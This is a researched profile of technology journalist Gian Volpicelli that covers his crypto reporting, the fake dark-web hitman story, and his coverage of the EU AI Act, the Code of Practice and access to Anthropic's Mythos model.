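# Gian Volpicelli: a technology journalist's career at Wired UK, Politico Europe and Bloomberg

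## Who is Gian Volpicelli, and what did he cover at Wired?

Gian M. Volpicelli is a Rome-born journalist who covers technology for Bloomberg News in Brussels. He spent about five years at Wired, where he wrote mainly about cryptocurrency and the politics around it. He then moved to Politico Europe to report on technology policy. His first book, a short guide to digital money, came out in 2021.

His posts, in order:

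- Early career: correspondent and editor for The Post Internazionale in Rome and London; freelance work for Vice
- 2017: contributing editor, Wired
- By 2021: senior editor, Wired UK
- Between late October 2021 and late April 2022: senior writer, Wired
- August 2022: technology reporter, Politico Europe
- August 2024: technology reporter, Bloomberg News

Most of this outline comes from two hiring notices on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism: *Volpicelli hired by Politico to cover tech in Europe* (Roush, 2022) and *Bloomberg hires Volpicelli to cover Europe tech* (Roush, 2024). The last two dates in the list are the months of those notices, so he may have started each job a little later.

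Volpicelli has two master's degrees, one from Luiss Guido Carli, a private university in Rome, and one from City, University of London. He also interned at the Center for Investigative Journalism. Roush lists his roles at The Post Internazionale, an Italian news outlet, as US correspondent, London correspondent, columnist, book reviewer and editor. He joined Wired in 2017 as a contributing editor, a title that magazines often give to regular writers who don't run a desk.

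OECD's *Gian Volpicelli*, a speaker's biography from 2021, describes him as a senior editor who co-edited Start, a section of the magazine, and wrote and edited stories on cryptocurrency, technology regulation and digital politics.

Volpicelli's move from senior editor to senior writer is harder to date because Ahmed's notice announcing it, *Volpicelli to cover intersection of tech and society for Wired*, is undated. Silva (2021) introduced him as senior editor at Wired UK in *Episode 71* of the Priv8 podcast on 27 October 2021. Angle and Ward (2022) hosted him as senior writer on *I&I*, a monthly economics podcast, on 28 April 2022. The change probably fell in the six months between, though podcast hosts don't always have a guest's latest title.

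A reorganisation probably explains it. Ahmed wrote that he was joining Wired's "all-new English-language newsroom", and at about that time Wired was merging its American and British publications. MediaPost's *'Wired' Merges U.S., U.K. Editions, Enhances Coverage Of International Tech Challenges* reported that the editor in chief, Gideon Lichfield, kept two print editions but had the two newsrooms work as a single team. Volpicelli's beat in the new newsroom was "cryptocurrency, politics, crypto-politics, regulation" and anything else where technology and society met. Cryptocurrency and politics overlap because many of the people who built the first cryptocurrencies did so out of distrust of governments and central banks, and because governments have had to decide what to do about those currencies.

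### The murder-for-hire investigation

The Wired story by Volpicelli that has attracted attention for the longest is partly about cryptocurrency, but mostly about people who wanted someone dead. Wired UK published "The Unbelievable Tale of a Fake Hitman" in December 2018, under a headline that also mentions a kill list, a vigilante and a murder. According to the summary on Longform's *Gian Volpicelli* page, the story found that the sites offering hitmen on the dark web (the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software) are all scams, but that some people still die.

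The vigilante was Chris Monteiro, an independent cybercrime researcher. The Express Tribune's *Besa Mafia* retells his side of the story. In 2016 Monteiro came across the best known of these sites, exposed it on his blog as a fraud, and received threats for it. He then got hold of the site's internal data, which contained hundreds of orders from real customers naming real targets. He tried to interest the London police, Britain's National Crime Agency and the FBI, with almost no success. In 2017 police arrested Monteiro because the man behind the site had planted false information online that made Monteiro look like its operator. They released him after two days. He told Wired that the customers were dangerous because they wanted someone killed, even though the site's killers did not exist.

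Vice reported the story before Wired did, although The Express Tribune credits Wired with reporting it first. Vice's *A Fake Dark Web Hitman Site is Linked to a Real Murder* came out before the murder case went to trial, and it described the site as an elaborate scam. It also reported that a hacker had published the site's customer records in May 2016, and that the FBI had read them and warned a Minnesota woman, Amy Allwine, that somebody had ordered her death. Judging by his headline and later accounts, Volpicelli added the longer story of Monteiro and the list, including the orders that police forces had but did little about.

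Her husband, Stephen Allwine, had placed the order. When no hitman came, he killed her himself. Investigators tied him to the order through a bitcoin address in a deleted backup file on one of his devices. It matched the address the customer had given the site. Slashdot's *How a Fake Murder-For-Hire Site Led To Real Convictions* quotes Brian Merchant's account in Harper's, which says that a court convicted Allwine of first-degree murder in January 2018 and sentenced him to life in prison. The Wired article appeared eleven months later.

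In a second, much less clear case, a 21-year-old American serviceman died in Indiana in June 2018, weeks after a user of the site had paid for his murder. The police ruled the death a suicide, according to Longreads, while the Express Tribune reports "suspicious circumstances". Nobody has shown that the order and the death were connected.

Romanian authorities arrested five men whom investigators believed to be behind the scheme only in 2022, as Vice's *The Alleged Scammers Behind the Most Notorious Murder for Hire Site* reported. By then, according to the Express Tribune, Monteiro's data had led to at least 25 arrests and more than 30 convictions in several countries, including Denmark and the United States. These figures are best treated as rough, since it is odd for convictions to outnumber arrests. There is no sign that the Wired article led to any of the arrests. During the pandemic,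 Monteiro gave his material to two other journalists, who describe in Vice how unqualified they felt to deal with a list of people targeted for murder. Their work became the podcast *Kill List*.

### The book and his views on digital money

Volpicelli also wrote *Cryptocurrency*, a book that Penguin Random House published on 15 July 2021 in a series of Wired guides. Its 224 pages cover where digital money came from, how it works, and the political and economic ideas that drive it. Much of the book explains the field's vocabulary. A blockchain is a shared public record of transactions, and mining is the energy-hungry computing that adds to it. Stablecoins are tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Smart contracts are programs that carry out an agreement without anyone having to enforce it. Forking is when one blockchain splits into two versions. According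 to the publisher's page for *Cryptocurrency* (2021), the central question is whether cryptocurrency will have the transformative economic and social effect that its champions claim.

He discussed the book on several podcasts. The longest episode, at just over two hours, was with the investor Matt Clifford in July 2021. TiB's *Gian Volpicelli* (2021) describes it as a conversation for people who feared it was too late to learn, and its reading list runs from the original Bitcoin paper to central banks' own digital currencies. That autumn, he and Silva discussed the politics of Bitcoin, how a network with no one in charge governs itself, and Facebook's bet on the metaverse. The fullest printed record of his own views is an interview from four months before the book.

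 Gourlay (2021), in *Bitcoin*, put the questions for the men's lifestyle site SLMan.

Bitcoin had just passed $60,000 for the first time when Volpicelli told Gourlay that he owned no cryptocurrency. Asked whether the price was a bubble, he said that he was no economist and disliked the word: "I will call it a bubble once that happens, not before!" The answer is slightly evasive, since the point of calling something a bubble is to do so before it bursts.

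He was less guarded about why the price was so volatile. Cryptocurrencies change hands on online exchanges faster than most assets do, he said, and no central bank steadies them, so the market overreacts to news. A few large holders own much of the supply, and one of them can move the price by selling. He also thought some of the movement was deliberate, caused by large, anonymous traders who dump one currency and buy another to shift prices. He half-excused Elon Musk, whose tweets also moved the market, because everyone could at least see him doing it.

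Volpicelli said the technology prevents one kind of fraud but not another. Bitcoin's public record makes it very hard to spend money you don't have, because anyone can check who owned what, and a cheat would have to win over more than half of the network. But it doesn't protect a buyer whose gold ring turns out to be pewter, because there is no bank to reverse the payment. In other settings, he liked that Bitcoin works without a bank. During the 2020 protests against police brutality in Nigeria, he said, human rights organisations lost their bank accounts and could move money only in Bitcoin, which he called the use its makers had first intended.

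He had doubts about particular products, such as Tether, the best-known stablecoin. It is supposed to have a dollar behind every token, but he pointed out that nobody outside the company knew whether it did. He did not know where cryptocurrencies would be in five years. He said he would watch the big technology companies, because Facebook could put a currency in front of billions of people, and the central banks, because their own digital payment systems might make the idea of digital money ordinary. He also advised readers to check whether anyone writing about crypto stood to gain from it, and to allow for ideology even in smart and honest people.

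This puts him somewhere between the enthusiasts and the people who think cryptocurrency is a fraud. Lichfield wanted Wired to take much the same position. MediaPost reported that his essay announcing the merger used blockchain as an example of a subject on which readers felt they had to pick a side, and argued that they shouldn't. Volpicelli's even-handedness may therefore be partly house style, though his suspicion of market manipulation and his disclosure that he held no coins were his own.

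He has continued to write about the politics of cryptocurrency. He later wrote a crypto story from Zanzibar for Bloomberg, and his next book, *Masters of Exit*, due in April 2027, is about Silicon Valley figures who want to leave existing states and build new societies, using cryptocurrency among other tools.

### Regulation, drones and AI before Brussels

Volpicelli covered regulation well before he moved to Brussels. In the Gourlay interview, he explained that regulators concentrated on the exchanges where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because there they can demand to know who the customer is. They had also gone after companies that sold tokens as if they were shares. The boom in digital art tokens reminded him of those earlier sales. He said that if a seller calls a token art, securities regulators have no power over it, and he wondered whether people in crypto had "just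 found a way to slip into a new skin".

It is less clear whether Volpicelli covered AI at Wired. Penguin's biography of him on the page for *Cryptocurrency* lists dark web assassination markets, Bitcoin mining, killer drones and AI regulation among the topics he has investigated. But it covers his whole career without dates or outlets, and Penguin wrote it after he had reached Bloomberg, so the entry on AI regulation could refer entirely to his work in Brussels. He may well have covered the drones for Wired. Descriptions of his beat from 2021 and 2022 name cryptocurrency, regulation and digital politics, but not AI. The Wired guides also suggest that AI was not his beat, since somebody else wrote the series' volume on artificial intelligence, published in March 2021.

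He announced his departure from Wired in July 2022 with a tweet that began "It has been a hell of a ride" (reproduced in Ahmed, 2022, *Wired reporter Volpicelli set to depart*). A month later, he revealed that he was joining Politico Europe.

A technology reporter in Brussels spends much of the week covering three EU institutions and the laws they make. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, amends those proposals and votes on them. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments meet, must also agree to most laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms must handle illegal content and other risks.

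## What did he report on the AI Act at Politico Europe?

Roush reported Volpicelli's move to Politico Europe on 30 August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When ChatGPT came out, the EU institutions had been working on the AI Act for more than a year and a half.

"ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI" appeared under Volpicelli's byline in March 2023. In March 2024, he, Mark Scott and others published a feature on the global contest over AI rules. He also reported for Politico on late changes to the Act's rules on facial recognition. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) lists that article under his name in its references.

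Many other reporters also covered the AI Act, and at least one was better known for it. When negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist interviewed Luca Bertuzzi, a Brussels technology journalist, and described him as "widely regarded as the leading source" on the talks.

### Why general-purpose models did not fit

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. Software that screens job applicants could face strict duties, for example, but a spam filter would not, as Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. An annex would list the high-risk uses. Anyone selling a system for one of them would first need certification, as the regulatory news service MLex explained in *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023).

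Regulators would determine a system's "intended purpose" from what its provider stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. That works for a program that ranks job applicants, since nobody can sell one without saying what it does, but it works badly for a language model, which can rank applicants, write a poem or help with computer code even if its maker mentions none of these uses.

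Read literally, the proposal would have placed no obligations on OpenAI and heavy ones on a small company that turned OpenAI's model into a hiring tool. The small company would have been responsible for a system whose most important part it had not built. Classifying a model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring would make nearly every capable model high-risk, even when it is used to write poems. Requiring makers to rule out dangerous uses doesn't solve the problem either. *Taxonomy to Regulation* notes that ChatGPT refuses malicious requests, but that users can "jailbreak" such systems, or get them to misbehave despite the safeguards.

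There is also a case for regulating the model itself. Jascha Bareis argued in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that a security gap or a bias in a model can spread to all the applications that other companies build on it. It makes sense to check for such faults once, at the company that develops the model and has the money and the data.

In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, warned in a public consultation that the draft did not address general-purpose models. Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating six-month presidency, suggested in November 2021 that such systems might need separate treatment. France took the question further in 2022. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared, but the relevant provisions had not changed since a Czech draft of late September,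 according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*.

The governments' text did not solve very much, though. A general-purpose system that might end up in a high-risk product would count as high-risk, but the Commission would set the actual duties later through implementing acts (binding rules that fill in the details of a law). Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) reported that critics found the definition too fuzzy and the legal burden on open-source projects too heavy. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who led Parliament's work on the Act with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, accused the Council of putting off the problem.

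### Parliament in the spring of 2023

Volpicelli's article appeared while Parliament was still trying to agree on its own position. An editor may have chosen the word "broke", since reporters often don't write their own headlines. Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* made nearly the same claim with a milder verb. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, similarly argued early that year that generative AI challenged the Act's whole approach to risk.

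On 17 March, MLex cited Politico's headline as an example of the excitement over ChatGPT and objected that governments had been debating such systems before the chatbot existed. It also worried about what politicians would do next. Ten days earlier, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had told an event at the Parliament that it was a bad idea "to keep adapting legislation to the latest fad". Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the AI Act, sounded calmer still. He told a hearing on 2 March that ChatGPT was one application, that there would be a different one tomorrow, and that existing rules already dealt with ChatGPT.

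MLex also criticized Breton. It said his examples, about where companies get their data and whether anyone consented, seemed to fall under the EU's data protection law, and that the Commission's proposal for the AI Act did not address general-purpose AI at all. MLex therefore objected to Politico's account of the cause, but did not dispute that the original plan had a gap.

Parliament's first attempts to fill the gap were rather crude. One idea was to put AI systems that write complex texts without human oversight on the high-risk list, according to Bird & Bird's *Artificial intelligence*. That would have made chatbots high-risk for their basic function. By mid-March the negotiators were discussing a more sensible idea, which was to split duties between the company that makes a model and the company that builds a product on it. The product company would need certification if its product had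 a high-risk use. The model company would have to document how the model behaves, assess how people might misuse it, and promise in its contracts to give the product company the information it needs.

The members postponed a committee vote due on 26 April because of ChatGPT and similar systems, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported that in mid-April the law was certain to cover such models, but it was still unclear how. This is good evidence for a modest version of the headline, that ChatGPT disrupted the timetable.

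### From Parliament's rules to the December deal

Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, set separate rules for foundation models, which it defined as models trained "on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many different tasks. Their makers would have to assess and reduce possible risks and register the models in an EU database before release, as Linklaters' *EU's AI Act moves to the final stage of adoption* explained. Makers of generative systems would also have to disclose that their content was machine-generated, design their models not to generate illegal material, and publish information about the copyrighted works in the training data, according to Portolano Cavallo's *The AI Act*.

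Parliament, the Council and the Commission then entered the trilogue, their closed negotiation. Parliament and Spain, which now held the Council presidency, favoured tiered rules, with the strictest duties for "high-impact" models. Those duties would include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail, and outside audits after release. The talks stalled on 10 November. France, Germany and Italy would not accept binding rules for foundation models, and on 18 November they circulated a joint paper, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported.

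France, Germany and Italy repeated the logic of 2021. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* quotes their paper as saying that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". In practice, the law would cover ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. Model makers would follow codes of conduct under what the three governments called "mandatory self-regulation". Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. The paper did leave room for sanctions later, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*.

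Principle was probably not the only motive. The German government enthusiastically supported the local AI company Aleph Alpha, and France had Mistral. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Mistral's lobbying was run by Cédric O, a co-founder who had been Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until the year before. Parliament was furious, and one member told Politico that the paper was "a declaration of war". GZERO Media repeats that quote without naming the Politico reporter, so Volpicelli can't be credited with reporting it. The threat to the Act was real, because the three countries were big enough to form a blocking minority in the Council and the European elections of June 2024 left little time for another round of negotiations.

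The Commission proposed a compromise that replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", with documentation and official monitoring for the most powerful. Meyer called this "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament wanted, and thought a delay into 2024 was quite likely.

In fact, the deal came within two weeks. The last session began on Wednesday 6 December, and after 22 hours the negotiators had agreed in principle on foundation models but were still stuck on how police could use AI, according to Baccini (2023), in *22 hours not enough*. They finished late on Friday night, after more than 33 hours of talks according to Deutsch (2023), in *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT*, or 37 according to Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*.

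Makers of general-purpose models now have to keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on their models the information they need, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of open-source models have to do only the last two. Makers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against hackers, whether or not the models are open. The three governments did get a concession, as the law left much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. But they had wanted a single category of model, with self-regulation throughout, and the final Act has two categories and binding duties for both, as the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* sets out.

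### Did ChatGPT break the plan?

In July 2026, Uuk disputed what he called "a tidy story" told by critics of the EU, that ChatGPT blindsided the negotiators and proved that regulators are always one product behind. His title reads like a reply to the 2023 headline, but he doesn't name Volpicelli. He argues that experts had pointed out the gap by 2021, that governments were already working on it when ChatGPT arrived, and that the law adapted.

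Uuk is not a neutral witness. He heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied on these provisions, and his biography credits him with helping to shape them. The early warning he cites came from his own employer. But MLex and Open Future, which did not share his motives, support his dates. Both place the Council's work on general-purpose AI before the release of ChatGPT.

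His account is weaker on how much legislators adapted the Act before ChatGPT. In the thirteen months after Slovenia raised the question, the governments got only as far as asking the Commission to decide the details later, while Parliament wrote a full set of rules in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Uuk more or less concedes this when he writes that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". Scholars with less at stake, including Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, also describe the legislators as surprised. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have mentioned general-purpose AI, but it might have contained little more than a promise to regulate the models later.

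The Commission had planned to regulate only uses of AI, but the final law also has what *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls a "parallel governance track" for general-purpose AI. The EU's plan to have an AI law survived, and negotiators closed the deal nine months after Politico's article. The headline overstated the cause but was about right on the damage. It also came out three months before Parliament voted on its rules, while Uuk was writing with three years of hindsight.

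In November 2023, the dispute over rules for makers of models like ChatGPT brought the Act closer to collapse than the lack of such rules ever had. Those rules have applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, which ChatGPT had not changed, have since been delayed until December 2027 under a deal that The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported in May.

Some critics think the repair itself was a mistake. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes a 2025 interview in which Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the Commission's draft, told a Swiss newspaper that alarm and time pressure don't produce solid laws. He was presumably thinking of 2023. Uuk thinks the legislature was doing its job in those months.

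### His last months at Politico

In the December deal, negotiators settled the last disputes only as principles and left the full text of the law for later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* (2023). The most sensitive dispute was over facial recognition. Parliament had voted for a complete ban on live scanning of faces in public, governments wanted exceptions for police and national security, and the deal allowed the scanning with safeguards. Small changes in wording could therefore matter a good deal, which made the late changes Volpicelli reported newsworthy.

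By the time of the March 2024 feature, the argument over AI rules had spread beyond Brussels. The US government had issued an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to report the results of safety tests on foundation models. Britain preferred light regulation and had persuaded the United States and China to sign a non-binding declaration on AI. The EU hoped that other countries would copy its law, as many had copied its privacy rules. Parliament gave the AI Act its final approval in March 2024, and the law was in force by the time Volpicelli's move to Bloomberg became public.

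## What has he covered at Bloomberg, and what has he said about AI himself?

Talking Biz News reported Volpicelli's move to Bloomberg on 12 August 2024, eleven days after the AI Act entered into force. Roush described the job as covering tech in Europe, which takes in a good deal more than AI. The Act itself had hardly begun to affect anyone, because its rules apply in stages. The bans on certain uses of AI, for example, started only in February 2025, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

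The stories below carry his byline. The list is certainly incomplete, since most of it comes from his author pages at Bloomberg and Fortune, which republishes some Bloomberg articles.

| Subject | Story | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Temu faces a second EU investigation, over misleading sales practices | November 2024 |
| Platforms | The EU's investigation of X tests its power over tech companies | December 2025 |
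| Platforms | The EU fines X | December 2025 |
| Platforms | Meta raises advertisers' fees to cover digital taxes | March 2026 |
| Platforms | X will change its verification system in Europe | March 2026 |
| AI companies | OpenAI's finance chief responds to Elon Musk's lawsuit (with Shirin Ghaffary) | January 2025 |
| AI policy | The US presses the EU over the Code of Practice (with Samuel Stolton and Alberto Nardelli) | April 2025 |
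| AI policy | Anthropic will give an EU agency access to its Mythos model | June 2026 |
| Security | Hackers steal European Commission data from an Amazon cloud account | March 2026 |
| Crypto | Crypto enthusiasts promote a plan for city-building in Zanzibar | January 2026 |

He has also written about the shopping site AliExpress and, in 2026, about the Cloud and AI Development Act, an EU initiative to get more data centres built in Europe.

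Half of the stories in the table are about platforms, and three of those are about X, which Musk owns. On 4 December 2025 Volpicelli described the EU's investigation of X as a test of the EU's influence while Donald Trump was president. The next day the Commission fined the company €120 million under the DSA, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that had once marked a verified account. In March 2026 he reported that X would change the verification system in Europe, so the fine seems to have had some effect.

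The OpenAI story is business news rather than policy news. The company's chief financial officer called Musk's legal challenge "lawfare", meaning he was using the courts to hurt a competitor.

None of the six stories on Volpicelli's Bloomberg page in March 2026 is about the AI Act, but that is weak evidence about his beat. The page presumably shows only a selection of his work, because the six stories span almost four months and a news agency reporter normally writes far more than that. Of the dozen stories known to be his, three deal with AI policy and only one directly with the AI Act. That count may be too low, because other outlets choose which Bloomberg articles to republish and probably prefer stories about Musk to stories about a technical code.

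### Washington's letter about the Code of Practice

The one story on the AI Act is *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (26 April 2025), in which Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to argue against the Code of Practice.

The voluntary Code, meant to fill in the details of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, was still a draft at the time. The final version covers transparency, copyright, and the safety and security of the most advanced systems, according to AP's *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply* (2025). Volpicelli and colleagues explained that a company that did not follow the Code might face more scrutiny from regulators, and that fines for developers of advanced models could reach 3 percent of annual sales. The Code is therefore less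 voluntary than it sounds, which is presumably why the US government sent a letter about it.

A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the letter had arrived. Its contents are less certain, since only one person described its complaints, including that the Code was excessively burdensome. That person asked for anonymity because the letter was not public.

It is also a little unclear what Washington wanted. The article opens with pressure on Europe to "ditch" the Code, but its next paragraph describes opposition to the Code "in its current form", which would leave room for a softer version. Agence Europe, which credited Bloomberg with revealing the letter, reported in *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* that the Americans insisted that the Code be withdrawn.

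American companies had already made similar complaints in public. An executive at Alphabet, Google's parent company, had objected to the Code's guidelines on copyright and outside testing. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had told a Brussels event in February that the Code was "unworkable and infeasible" and that Meta would not sign it as it stood. He had also said that the Trump administration was prepared to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure the administration understood what they experienced. Volpicelli and colleagues quoted him on this but did not claim that Meta had prompted the letter.

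Relations were bad for other reasons too. That week the EU had fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million for breaking competition rules, and a spokesman for the US National Security Council had called the fines "economic extortion".

The Commission published the Code in July 2025, two months later than Volpicelli and colleagues had expected. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to Lawfare. Google signed despite its parent company's objections. Meta refused, and Kaplan wrote on LinkedIn that some of the measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported. That story has no byline on Bloomberg's page, so it can't be credited to Volpicelli, even though he had covered Kaplan's earlier threat.

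### Delays, Mythos and enforcement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which were due in August 2026, and partly blamed member states for not being ready, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews that the delay would hurt consumers. He said a biased model could cause someone to be refused a loan, and that person might never know.

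The AI Omnibus, the law that made the change, gave high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028 and other high-risk uses until December 2027. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

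Volpicelli's Mythos story came out before the Commission had its powers over the most advanced models. Anthropic had previewed Mythos in April 2026 but restricted access because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Selected organisations could test it through Project Glasswing. US authorities and some American banks, including Goldman Sachs, had early access, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model soon after its introduction, but no EU agency had access.

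On 1 June, Volpicelli (2026) reported in *Anthropic to give EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos* that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing. Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco the previous Thursday to ask Anthropic's executives for access, after weeks without progress. In another version of the article, *Anthropic to give Mythos to first EU body ahead of wider release*, he added that finance ministers across Europe had also been pushing for access.

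His sources were again anonymous. Anthropic declined to comment, and a Commission spokesperson said only that the talks were progressing. Anthropic confirmed the news the next day, when it announced that 150 more organisations, including ENISA, in some 15 countries would join Glasswing, as CPO Magazine reported.

Since August 2025, makers of the most advanced models had been required to tell the Commission when they knew they were developing one, but the Commission could not enforce this for the first year. Its AI Office, which supervises these companies, collected information from them and held technical talks about how to improve their practices, according to a Commission guide to the Act.

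On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order companies to fix problems. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. Lawfare counts these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

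They probably would not have got Mythos to ENISA any sooner by themselves, because the AI Office examines models to check whether their makers comply with the law, not to give a cybersecurity agency a tool for finding security flaws in computer systems.

Other rules that took effect the same day are easier for the public to notice. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio made or altered with AI) need labels. AI-generated content must also carry marks that software can detect, according to the European Commission.

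There is no known story by Volpicelli on the Omnibus or the start of enforcement. His latest known article is the Mythos one, so it is not certain that he still worked for Bloomberg in late 2026. He probably did, since there is no sign that he has left and his Bluesky profile, reproduced on Flashes, describes him as a journalist at Bloomberg, although the profile is undated.

### His own views on AI

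Volpicelli has no known public position on the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it. He does seem to take part in events, as Global Data Innovation has a speaker's page for him, but the page has only a short biography and doesn't list any events or remarks. He may well have said something about AI on a podcast, or on a panel that left no transcript.

He was more open about cryptocurrency, notably in the Gourlay interview. We can't infer his views on AI from those opinions, because doubting an unregulated currency market doesn't commit anyone to a view on how to regulate language models.

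Volpicelli's articles are weak evidence of his own views on AI. In the story about the American letter, the people quoted attack the Code or the EU's technology rules in general, and nobody defends them. That doesn't show that he agrees with the critics, because the attack was the news, he wrote the story with two colleagues, and the only EU official they quoted only confirmed that the letter had arrived. The Mythos story makes the Commission's frustration easy to sympathise with, but officials flying to San Francisco to ask a company for its model is a good story whatever the reporter thinks of the AI Act.
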